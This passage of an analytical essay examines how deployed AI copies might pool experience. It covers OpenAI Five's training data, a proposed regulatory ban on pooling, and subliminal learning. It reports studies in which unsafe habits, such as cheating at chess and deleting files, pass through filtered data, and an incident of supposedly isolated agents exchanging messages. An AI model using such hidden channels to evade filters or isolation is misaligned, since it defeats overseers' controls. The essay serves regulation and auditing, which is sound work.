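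He argues against the idea that AI researchers could produce a superintelligence inside a data centre. His argument makes pooled job experience more important, but it also implies slower progress, since copies have to meet real customers and wait for them to respond.

Forethought replies that people could record the missing experience quickly. If 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job after four months. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is roughly 670,000 hours, or about eight 40-year careers. That would be plenty for a model that learned as efficiently as a person, but a model that needed 1,000 times as much experience would learn only as much as a person does in 670 hours, or about four months of work.

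The recordings would show what people already do, so a model trained on them would begin as an imitator. Forethought accepts that skills specific to one role would take longer, because only one person may hold that role. Firms might also refuse to share their records with a developer that serves their competitors, or insist on a private version of the model, which would learn more slowly.

### A formula for the time

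The formula below is the author's own illustration and doesn't come from any of these sources. Let *H* be the hours of work in a long human career, *N* the number of copies working around the clock, and *k* the number of hours of experience a model needs for each hour a person needs. If the copies' experience added up perfectly, they would match the career in *kH*/*N* hours. Some of it will overlap or go to waste, so the formula raises *N* to a power *a* between 0 and 1:

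*T* = *kH* / *N*^*a*.

When *a* is 1, doubling the number of copies halves the time. When *a* is 0.5, halving the time takes four times as many copies. Forty years at 2,000 hours a year gives an *H* of 80,000. With 10,000 copies, the results are:

| Experience needed compared with a person | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The same (*k* = 1) | 8 hours | 800 hours (33 days) |
| 1,000 times as much (*k* = 1,000) | 8,000 hours (11 months) | 800,000 hours (91 years) |

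The table covers both the fast and slow views. Patel's intelligence explosion scenario belongs in the top row because he assumes a model that learns as well as a person. His doubts about current models belong in the bottom row.

The formula assumes there is enough work for all the copies. With *k* at 1,000, AI tax advisers would need 80 million hours of cases even if pooling were perfect. That is a year's work for 40,000 human advisers, and some countries have fewer advisers than that. To achieve the bottom-left figure of 11 months, a firm might therefore have to take on all of a country's tax advice work before its copies had learned the job.

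### Estimating *k* from Dota 2

The best-documented case of pooled practice passing the best humans is OpenAI Five, a system that plays Dota 2, a video game in which teams of five play matches lasting about 45 minutes. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the system beat the reigning world champions 2–0 in April 2019. It learned by playing against itself rather than by imitating humans.

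OpenAI put its Dota 2 system's experience at about 45,000 years of play, gathered in ten months. Greg Brockman of OpenAI estimated that a person needs 12,000 to 20,000 hours to become a professional, according to *Openai dota 2 bot ai five 5v5 matches*. Since 45,000 years is 394 million hours, the system used roughly 20,000 to 33,000 times as much practice as a professional. The count depends on whether each of the five players on a team is counted separately. The Register's *What does it take for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2* (2018) noted that, when the system was playing 180 years a day, counting them separately raised the figure to 900.

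Part of this practice was avoidable. OpenAI's engineers changed the game version, the network or the training code more than twenty times during training. They later trained a new system from scratch in the final set-up. With about a fifth of the computation, it won over 98 per cent of its games against the old one. If its hours of play fell in the same proportion, *k* drops to between 4,000 and 7,000.

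Starting from imitation may further reduce the practice needed. AlphaStar, which began by imitating human players, had at most 200 years of practice per agent when it beat a StarCraft professional. That is only about 100 times a professional's practice, going by Brockman's figures for Dota. The comparison is rough because the games are different, but it suggests that estimates based on learning from scratch are too high for a system that already works at human level.

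There is much less public evidence for language models. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel notes that nobody has published a well-fitted trend for how reinforcement learning improves them as it scales. He cites Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, who estimated from OpenAI's benchmark charts that a gain like the one between two generations of GPT would take about a million times more reinforcement learning. This estimate measures computation, not hours of experience, and it rests on a few charts. If it's even roughly right, though, *k* isn't constant, and each further gain requires a larger multiple than the last.

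### Estimating *a* from batch sizes

Whether 10,000 copies learn much faster than 1,000 depends on how much each copy adds to an update. Every attempt produces a proposed change to the weights, and part of that change is noise from the particular game or client. Averaging over more attempts reduces the noise. Once the average is accurate, further attempts refine it, but the model still takes only one step from it.

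*An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), by Sam McCandlish and colleagues, describes this with a critical batch size, *B*_c. A batch is the set of examples behind one update. If each update uses *B* examples, the number of updates needed to reach a given skill is about

*S* = *S*_min (1 + *B*_c/*B*),

where *S*_min is the number needed with unlimited examples. If every copy supplies an equal share of the batch and updates take a fixed time, this gives a value for *a* at any size of fleet:

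*a* = 1 / (1 + *B*/*B*_c).

When the batch is a tenth of the critical size, *a* is 0.91, and extra copies are nearly as good as extra time. At the critical size *a* is 0.5, and at ten times the critical size it is 0.09. The time never falls below *S*_min updates, however many copies there are, so a formula with a fixed *a* overestimates how much very large fleets speed up learning.

Berner and colleagues tested batch sizes directly. OpenAI Five reached the same skill about 2.5 times as fast when it played eight times as many games at once, which makes *a* about 0.44 (log 2.5 / log 8). They had hoped for a value closer to 1. McCandlish and colleagues had estimated the noise in an early version of the same game, and their estimate suggests a critical batch of at least ten million. If both studies counted examples in the same way, the formula would have predicted a speed-up of about 7.4.

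The timing of the test probably explains some of the gap. It covered only about the first week of training, when a beginner's mistakes are so obvious that a few games reveal them. Berner and colleagues suspect that large batches help more later in training, and they didn't retune the other settings for each batch size. McCandlish and colleagues also found more noise in the full game than in a one-against-one version, which they attribute to the full game's greater variety of situations. Jobs in the real economy are more varied still, so many more copies may be useful there than in a game.

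The two parameters also overlap. OpenAI Five's ratio of 20,000 comes from a system that played tens of thousands of games at once, so the ratio already includes the experience that parallel play wasted. Using that ratio with an *a* of 0.44 would count the waste twice. For the same reason, 91 years is probably too pessimistic if the 1,000 comes from a system that trained in parallel.

### Waiting for outcomes

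Extra copies can't shorten the wait for a result. If improvement takes *R* rounds, each building on the one before, and each round's outcome takes time *D* to arrive, the whole process takes at least *R* × *D*.

In the earlier example of imitating successful attempts, a method that worked 1.1 times as often as the others took about 145 rounds to spread. That would take 12 days with two-hour rounds, like those of Cursor's Tab, but 145 years if each round had to wait a year for a tax office to respond. A sensible firm would be faster, because it would compare the methods' success rates and switch as soon as the difference was clear. It would still have to wait a year for the first comparison, and another year for every later idea that depended on the result.

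The usual remedy, as Sutskever describes it, is a value function, which estimates how well a task is going before it is finished, as AlphaGo's value network did for Go. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows she has made a mistake long before the game ends. Without such an estimate, a model working on a long task learns nothing until someone grades the final answer.

OpenAI Five relied on the same idea. A game could take up to two hours, so waiting for complete games would have allowed only one update every two hours. Instead, the machines sent their data after about 34 seconds of play, and the network estimated what would follow. Training slowed considerably when the data came from weights only about eight versions old, a delay of a few minutes. Outcomes that arrive after a year would come from copies that behaved quite differently from the current ones. Some training methods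 cope better with old data than OpenAI's did, but none shortens the wait for an outcome such as a tax office's reply.

A value function also has to learn from real outcomes before anyone can trust it. An experienced adviser can often tell that a claim will fail, so a model could imitate her judgement and save a year of waiting. Where her judgement is wrong, the copies would inherit the mistake and train towards it until the real outcomes came in.

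### Ten thousand copies of the same lesson

Copies that start from the same weights and do similar work tend to have similar experiences. A standard result in statistics shows how much this costs. If the lessons of any two copies have a correlation of *r*, then averaging *N* of them removes only as much noise as averaging

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With a correlation of just 0.01, 10,000 copies are worth 99 independent learners, and a million copies are worth 100. Sending copies to different clients, or having them try different methods on purpose, would lower the correlation.

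Rare cases are the best reason to keep adding copies. Patel doubts that a millionth AI consultant would see anything important that the other 999,999 had missed. A reader replying on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that in some jobs, such as research, even the billionth copy would see something important that the others had missed.

A short calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose each copy has a chance *f* of meeting a certain kind of case in a year. The chance that the millionth copy meets it and none of the others do is

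*f*(1 − *f*)^999,999.

This chance peaks at about 0.37 in a million, when *f* is one in a million. We could therefore expect one new discovery from the millionth copy only if the job contained at least 2.7 million different kinds of very rare case. Tax advice may not have that many that change what an adviser should do, but scientific research might, because every answer raises new questions. Patel's doubt is probably right for routine consulting, and his reader is probably right about research.

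### Diminishing returns

Each additional batch of experience tends to improve a model less than the one before, even when all of it is new. Patel guesses that gains from deployment will follow a power law in the number of copies, though nobody has measured this.

Human organisations offer a measured comparison. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20 per cent each time a factory's total output doubled. Later studies of other industries found faster and slower rates. If an AI tax adviser's errors followed Wright's curve, they would fall as

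errors ∝ *n*^(−0.32),

where *n* is the number of cases handled. A thousand times as many cases would remove 89 per cent of the errors. Removing 89 per cent of what remained would take another thousand-fold increase, to a million times the original number. The first thousand copies would achieve far more than the next hundred thousand.

Some learning curves also level off, as Waymo's safety advantage over typical drivers did. A power law with no floor implies that experience can prevent every error, even those caused by a client's missing receipts.

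### From a career's hours to the best human

Pooling as many hours of experience as a human career contains is far from enough to match the best person in that field. Sutskever imagines two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel both expect the second to have the better career. Sutskever says today's models resemble the first student, who does well mainly on the kinds of problem she has practised.

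The best human may also be much better than others with the same experience. Suppose a typical adviser makes four errors per 100 returns at the end of her career, and the best adviser makes one. On Wright's curve, copies that had caught up with the typical adviser would need about 74 times as much experience to match the best. The 8 hours in the table would become 25 days, and the 11 months would become 68 years. If the copies' curve levelled off at two errors per 100 returns, they would never match the best adviser.

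However, a system can exceed the individual bound without beating the best human at everything. An imitator that combines several specialists' knowledge may exceed it before its copies have pooled any experience.

Pooling is likely to work fastest where copies can practise the real task at will and get a clear result within hours. OpenAI Five had both advantages, and it went from random play to beating the world champions in ten months. It played a version of the game with only 17 of the 117 characters. When OpenAI opened it to the public, it won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games, but 29 teams beat it.

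Programming and formal mathematics come closest to these conditions, although automatic checks can be wrong. Reed points to evidence that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software fixes that automatic graders accept in one well-known benchmark. If the checks were reliable and the AI copies started at human level, passing the best programmers within months would be consistent with what happened in Dota.

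Results in tax advice, medicine and management are slower and noisier. If each important lesson takes a year to confirm and ten of them each build on the one before, the copies need a decade even if they learn from each case as well as a person does.

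## Whether a ban on pooling would keep imitators bounded

Pooled copies might learn in weeks what a single copy would need years to learn. A government or a cautious company that wanted an imitator to stay at human level might therefore forbid pooling. It could do so with five rules, each added to the ones before it:

1. Nobody merges the weights of copies that trained separately.
2. Nobody trains a copy on another copy's trajectories.
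3. Copies don't share a memory.
4. Copies don't send each other messages.
5. Nobody uses what copies produce to train later models.

A ban on pooling would have to start on the day of release, because developers routinely train a model by running many attempts in parallel and using them all to update one set of weights. A ban that covered this training would rule out most current models.

### What each rule would stop, and what it would cost

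A ban on merging weights would be the least disruptive. A firm that can't average its AI tax advisers' weights can still train one model on all their trajectories, which tends to preserve rare lessons better. The ban would hurt organisations that can't gather their records in one place, such as a group of hospitals whose patient files must stay on each hospital's own computers.

Forbidding training on other copies' trajectories would end the kind of loop that Cursor runs every few hours. Each copy could still learn from its own clients. If 1,000 copies each handle 2,000 cases a year, a copy would learn from 2,000 cases instead of two million. If errors followed Wright's curve for aircraft factories, it would make about nine times as many as a model trained on everything. The rule would also make faults harder to correct. If one copy started leaving the risks out of its letters, the firm could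 find the bad letters, but it couldn't use them to train the other 999 copies to avoid the same habit, so somebody would have to write new examples by hand.

Without a shared memory, lessons could no longer spread between copies within minutes. In most of the experiments with frozen weights, that would have lowered accuracy by a few percentage points, though the coding agents that rewrote their own tools would have lost 14 to 20 points. A ban is harder to apply to client files. If a farmer writes on Monday and again on Thursday, a different copy may answer her the second time, and it needs to know what she has already heard. If the firm withheld her file from that copy, it would give her worse service than a human office would. But if the regulator exempts client files, the copies still have a shared store, and general lessons can end up in it.

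A ban on messages between copies would prevent them from dividing up a large job. It would also prevent one copy from checking another's work, which a firm may want for safety. Such a ban can fail in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines an incident in which supposedly isolated agents exchanged messages.

Keeping copies' output away from later models would be by far the most expensive rule. As Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, language models now write training data for other models, filter training text, label which answers are better and judge the results. A developer would have to pay people to do this work instead, and remove everything that copies had written from the web pages it collects. In return, one generation's lessons would reach the next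 only through people.

### What survives a complete ban

If a firm obeys all five rules, its imitator still has what it learned from thousands of demonstrators, and it may outperform every one of them as soon as it is deployed. To remove that advantage, the firm would have to train each imitator on a single person's behaviour, and no one produces nearly enough text for that.

A ban on pooling also wouldn't slow the copies down. A copy that works at a human pace but never stops gets through the 80,000 hours of a 40-year career in about nine years. If it reads and writes ten times as fast as a person, it needs 11 months, plus any time it spends waiting for a client or the tax office.

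The firm can also give one difficult case to 1,000 copies that never communicate, and have a senior adviser or a program choose the best answer. This makes a rare success much more likely and raises the quality of the chosen answer. If answer quality is normally distributed, the best of 1,000 will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, a level that fewer than one in a thousand single attempts reach. More copies add little, since the best of a million is only about 4.9 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing the best answer also doesn't remove errors that all the copies share. Even so, a regulator who wanted to prevent this kind of selection would have to limit how often a firm may ask the same question.

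The biggest gap in the ban is duplication. One copy could study tax law for longer than any human career, learning only from its own cases, and the firm could then load its weights onto every machine. All 1,000 copies would then have that one copy's experience, even though nobody had merged copies, trained one on another's trajectories, or let them share notes or messages.

Letting a single copy keep studying is slower than pooling, but it has no obvious end point, and a copy that studied for 100 years would be in a position no person has been in. In its plan for human-like systems, Conjecture claims only that we are familiar with how people behave within the usual range, not that human thinking would stay safe through 100,000 years of self-improvement.

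### A cap on experience

A regulator could respond by limiting each copy's total experience since release to the length of a human career. The count would have to pass from a copy to its duplicates:

duplicate's total = original's total at the time of copying + duplicate's own hours.

Each copy's hour count would have to include the experience it inherited. Otherwise a firm could reset the count by duplicating an experienced copy. Practice in simulation would have to count too. When a copy reached 80,000 hours, the firm would retire it or return it to the release weights.

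But some learners get more out of an hour of experience than others. A model that needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person would reach the cap after learning what a person learns in 80 hours, or two weeks of work, so the cap would make learning at work almost pointless. If a new algorithm needed only half as much experience as a person, the same cap would let a model learn as much as a person does in two full careers. The regulator would have to adjust the limit whenever learning methods improved, using estimates that are currently very rough.

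Selection is another way around the cap. A firm could run 1,000 copies for a year, test them, keep the best one, duplicate it 1,000 times and repeat this for 40 years. No copy would have more than 40 years of experience.

Suppose luck makes some copies improve more than others in a given year, with a standard deviation of σ, and the gains last. Choosing the best of 1,000 each year and copying it adds about 3.2σ a year beyond the average improvement, or 130σ over 40 years. If the firm instead let 1,000 copies work separately for 40 years and chose once at the end, their accumulated luck would have a standard deviation of √40 × σ, about 6.3σ, and the best copy would be only 20σ ahead of the average. Choosing yearly gains more than six times as much because every round starts from the previous winner, as in cattle breeding.

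The calculation assumes that the firm's test measures real skill and that there is always room to improve, so actual gains would be smaller. Still, the surviving copy would have benefited from up to 40,000 years of experience without seeing another copy's work. This is pooling, though it passes very little information. Choosing one copy out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so 40 choices take about 400, compared with the trillion bits Hinton describes for a single exchange of weights.

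The regulator could also count the discarded copies' hours, or it could forbid firms from copying anything except the release model. Under the second rule, every new copy would start as a beginner, and whatever a copy had learned would be lost when it retired. This comes closest to the situation of human staff, but new copies would know nothing about last year's cases, and firms would have to explain that to new clients.

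### Lessons that people and documents carry

Even a firm that follows these rules can't stop lessons spreading between copies through ordinary work. An AI tax adviser might build a spreadsheet that correctly handles a difficult tax relief for farmers. The human staff then install it for everyone, including the other copies. All the copies now get that relief right, though none has sent another a message. Tools can carry a lot of skill this way, as the coding agents' improvements showed.

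Clients also carry lessons between copies. An accountant who consults several copies may paste one copy's answer into a conversation with another and ask whether it is right. A person can move only a few sentences at a time, but people tend to repeat advice that worked, which provides the selection signal that unfiltered exchange between copies lacks.

The web is the slowest of these routes. People publish articles, forum posts and code that copies helped to write, and a developer later collects the pages to train its next model. The rule against training on copies' output forbids this, but a developer can follow the rule only if it can tell which pages a copy helped to write.

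Closing all these routes would mean forbidding a copy to read anything another copy helped write. As more people write with AI, that would exclude much of what human advisers read at work, and the copy would fall behind them. The individual bound doesn't require such a ban, because a copy that reads a published guide is in the same position as a human adviser who reads it, provided the copy reads no more than she could.

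### Lessons hidden in unrelated text

A filter on subject matter may not be enough to keep one copy's experience away from another. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an effect they named subliminal learning, which makes it less certain that a copy the firm trained only on other copies' shopping lists would learn no tax law from them.

In one experiment, researchers instructed a language model, the teacher, to love owls. They then asked it to continue lists of random-looking numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything but numbers. They trained a student, which started from the same base model, on the remaining lists without showing it the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose owls more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the original model (Hughes 2026, *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*).

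The effect depended on the shared starting point. A preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a model from the Qwen family, for example. Cloud and colleagues offered a mathematical explanation, and a simplified version shows why shared weights matter. Suppose training made small changes Δ₁, Δ₂, … to the teacher's weights, and that raising weight *i* by one unit changes some output by *g*ᵢ. The teacher's output then differs from the original model's by

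*s* = *g*₁Δ₁ + *g*₂Δ₂ + …

A student that starts from the original weights and takes one training step towards the teacher's output changes each weight *i* by η*sg*ᵢ, where η is the learning rate. To see whether the two sets of changes point the same way, multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

Σ (η*sg*ᵢ) Δᵢ = η*s*².

Because a square can't be negative, the student moves overall in the teacher's direction, or at worst sideways, even if the output is a number and the teacher's training was about owls. The argument requires the student to start from the same weights as the teacher, since otherwise its values of *g*ᵢ would be different. Copies of one model meet this condition exactly. The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strong the preference will become.

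Later experiments extended the effect from preferences to skills and habits. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words. They then had it answer 11,000 unrelated everyday requests, removed anything about counting or spelling, and trained a student on the rest. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) used trajectories from a teacher that habitually deleted files and accounts. The teacher carried out safe tasks, and the researchers discarded every trajectory that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe".

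| What the teacher had | What the student trained on | Original model | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill at counting letters | Answers to unrelated requests | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct |
| Habit of cheating at computer chess | Number lists | Cheated in 10.9% of games | Cheated in 58.3% |
| Habit of deleting things | Filtered trajectories from safe tasks | Deleted first in 1.2% of trials | Deleted first in 35.5% |

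The letter-counting result matters most for pooling, because it shows a skill passing between models through text on other subjects. A second student, trained on the original model's answers to the same requests, didn't improve. But the base model could already count letters a little, so the text may have strengthened an existing ability.

To test a new ability, Dubiński and colleagues taught a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network. The student trained on lists of words and unrelated answers. Its predictions then explained 38 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92 per cent for the teacher and 27 per cent for a simple linear formula. This worked only when the student saw the probabilities the teacher gave to possible next words. A student that trained on the written text alone learned the right format for its answers but nothing about the network.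 The students fell short of their teachers in all of these experiments, so this is a poor way to pool experience on purpose, but it is still a problem for a ban because it can happen by accident.

### How robust the hidden channel is

Researchers still disagree about when subliminal learning occurs. Much of the dispute concerns LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect was strongest at middling ranks and disappeared when all the weights were trained. The effect was also fragile: one student that had acquired a liking for wolves mentioned them in 50.4 per cent of answers when the conversation opened with the standard instructions used in training, but in only 12.9 per cent without them.

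Feng and colleagues dispute the conclusion about LoRA. When they adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. After training on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. Training all the weights did produce the effect with far more data, and *Subliminal Steering* (2026) also reports transfer without LoRA. The effect is therefore probably not an artefact of LoRA, though a firm that uses LoRA to save money when fine-tuning its copies has more reason to worry about it.

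Feng's team also found that penalties that keep a student's weights close to their original values strengthened the transfer. Without this finding, a regulator might have relied on such penalties to keep a copy close to the approved imitator.

The evidence on different base models is also mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another model family. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) searched more widely in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small models and many training settings. They counted the students that showed a stronger preference than every comparison student. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students did, with a typical gain of 35 percentage points among them. When one was a Pythia model and the other an OLMo, 14 per cent did, with a typical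 gain of 2.5 points. Transfer therefore does not strictly require a shared starting point, but it is much more common and much stronger with one.

A developer could make a ban on pooling more effective by training each successor from new random weights instead of continuing from the old model. Much less of what the old model's copies learned should then pass to the successor through unrelated text. But the developer would have to pay for the whole training again, and lessons written in plain words would still get through.

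Copies can also influence a successor without writing any of its training data. Feng and colleagues describe a method, developed by other researchers, in which a model with a hidden preference only selects examples from an existing collection. Each example pairs a better answer with a worse one, and the method keeps the pairs that the preference explains best. A student trained on those pairs can acquire the preference, so a ban on using copies' output would have to cover their judgements as well as their text.

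### What a ban could still achieve

A leaky ban may still slow imitators' improvement a great deal, which would give regulators and rivals time to notice what was happening. A copy learning alone, even as efficiently as a person, would need nine years to match a career's experience, while 10,000 pooled copies might take hours or weeks. If the lone copy needed 1,000 times as much experience, it would take about 9,000 years, so in practice it would stay roughly as good as it was on release day.

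A ban would also help keep each copy comparable with a person, even if 1,000 copies together could do far more than any one person. A client, a court or an insurer deals with one copy at a time, and could judge its work by the standards that apply to a human adviser.

A ban would also keep safety tests valid for longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes a hypothetical programming assistant that passes its safety tests and then keeps learning from users, including security researchers with good reasons to discuss vulnerabilities. After six months the assistant knows more about attacking software than it did when it passed, although nobody intended this. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, adds that such learning could bring back a bias that the developer had removed. *How might continual learning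 affect safety and alignment?* warns that goals and values could spread from one instance to another through shared memory or training. Under a ban, a bad habit would be more likely to stay with the copy that picked it up.

These arguments are about systems that keep learning. They support parts of a ban but don't propose one, and some also count against the five rules. If 1,000 copies each learn from their own clients and never share, testers will have 1,000 different models to examine instead of one. Chan notes in the abstract of a talk titled *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting* that many methods of evaluation and alignment assume a single model that doesn't change. A pooled model that the firm updates once a month is closer to that than 1,000 separate learners are. Freezing every copy's weights would be best for testing and simpler than the rules on merging and trajectories,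 but it would also stop individual copies from learning through their weights.

*angles of attack for continual learning safety* favours methods that shift learning towards text. People can read notes but not weight changes, so a regulator who cared mainly about oversight might allow a shared notebook and forbid training on other copies' cases, even though the notebook spreads lessons faster.

Companies that already train on their users' sessions, such as Cursor, would probably oppose a ban. A company that obeyed the ban when its competitors didn't would fall behind them.

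### What an auditor could check

Frozen weights are the easiest thing to verify. A program can compute a hash, a short string of characters, from any file, and changing a single weight changes the hash. If every running copy's hash matches the release model's, nobody has merged, retrained or replaced the copies' weights. The check doesn't cover notes and messages, or machines the auditor doesn't know about.

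If copies are allowed to learn from their own clients, their hashes will differ and the auditor will need training records too. For each training step, the firm would store the data, the settings, and the copy's hash before and after. The auditor could then repeat the step and check that the final hash matches, provided the firm had set up its computers to give identical results every time.

An inspector wouldn't have to repeat every training step. If the firm had slipped other copies' cases into 3 per cent of the steps, rerunning 100 steps at random would expose it 95 per cent of the time. A single forbidden merge with another copy's weights is much harder to catch this way because it takes only one step, which a random sample of 100 out of 10,000 would include 1 per cent of the time. To find a merge, she would do better to look first at steps in which the weights moved unusually far.

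To check shared memory, the auditor would want a log of which copy wrote each entry and which copies read it. A firm can leave things out of a log, so she could also tell one copy about a tax office in a town that doesn't exist, then ask the others about it a month later. If any of them had heard of the office, information had passed between the copies, even if the log didn't show it.

Reading the training data would not reliably reveal hidden transfer. Dang and colleagues found that neither keyword filters nor a language-model auditor prevented it. They also warn that filtering can itself create a signal. Their filter kept between 64 and 245 of every 400 trajectories from the biased teachers, but nearly all of those from the comparison teachers. Even if each remaining trajectory looked harmless, the pattern of what was removed could reveal which kind of teacher produced the data, so an auditor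 should ask for the rejected trajectories too.

She could also examine the weights directly. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a way to identify a hidden trait from a student's LoRA add-on without access to the training data, using directions that correspond to words in the base model. That might reveal a fondness for owls. For a skill such as letter counting, the auditor could train a fresh copy on only the cases in the suspect copy's record, and investigate if the suspect was much better than the fresh one.
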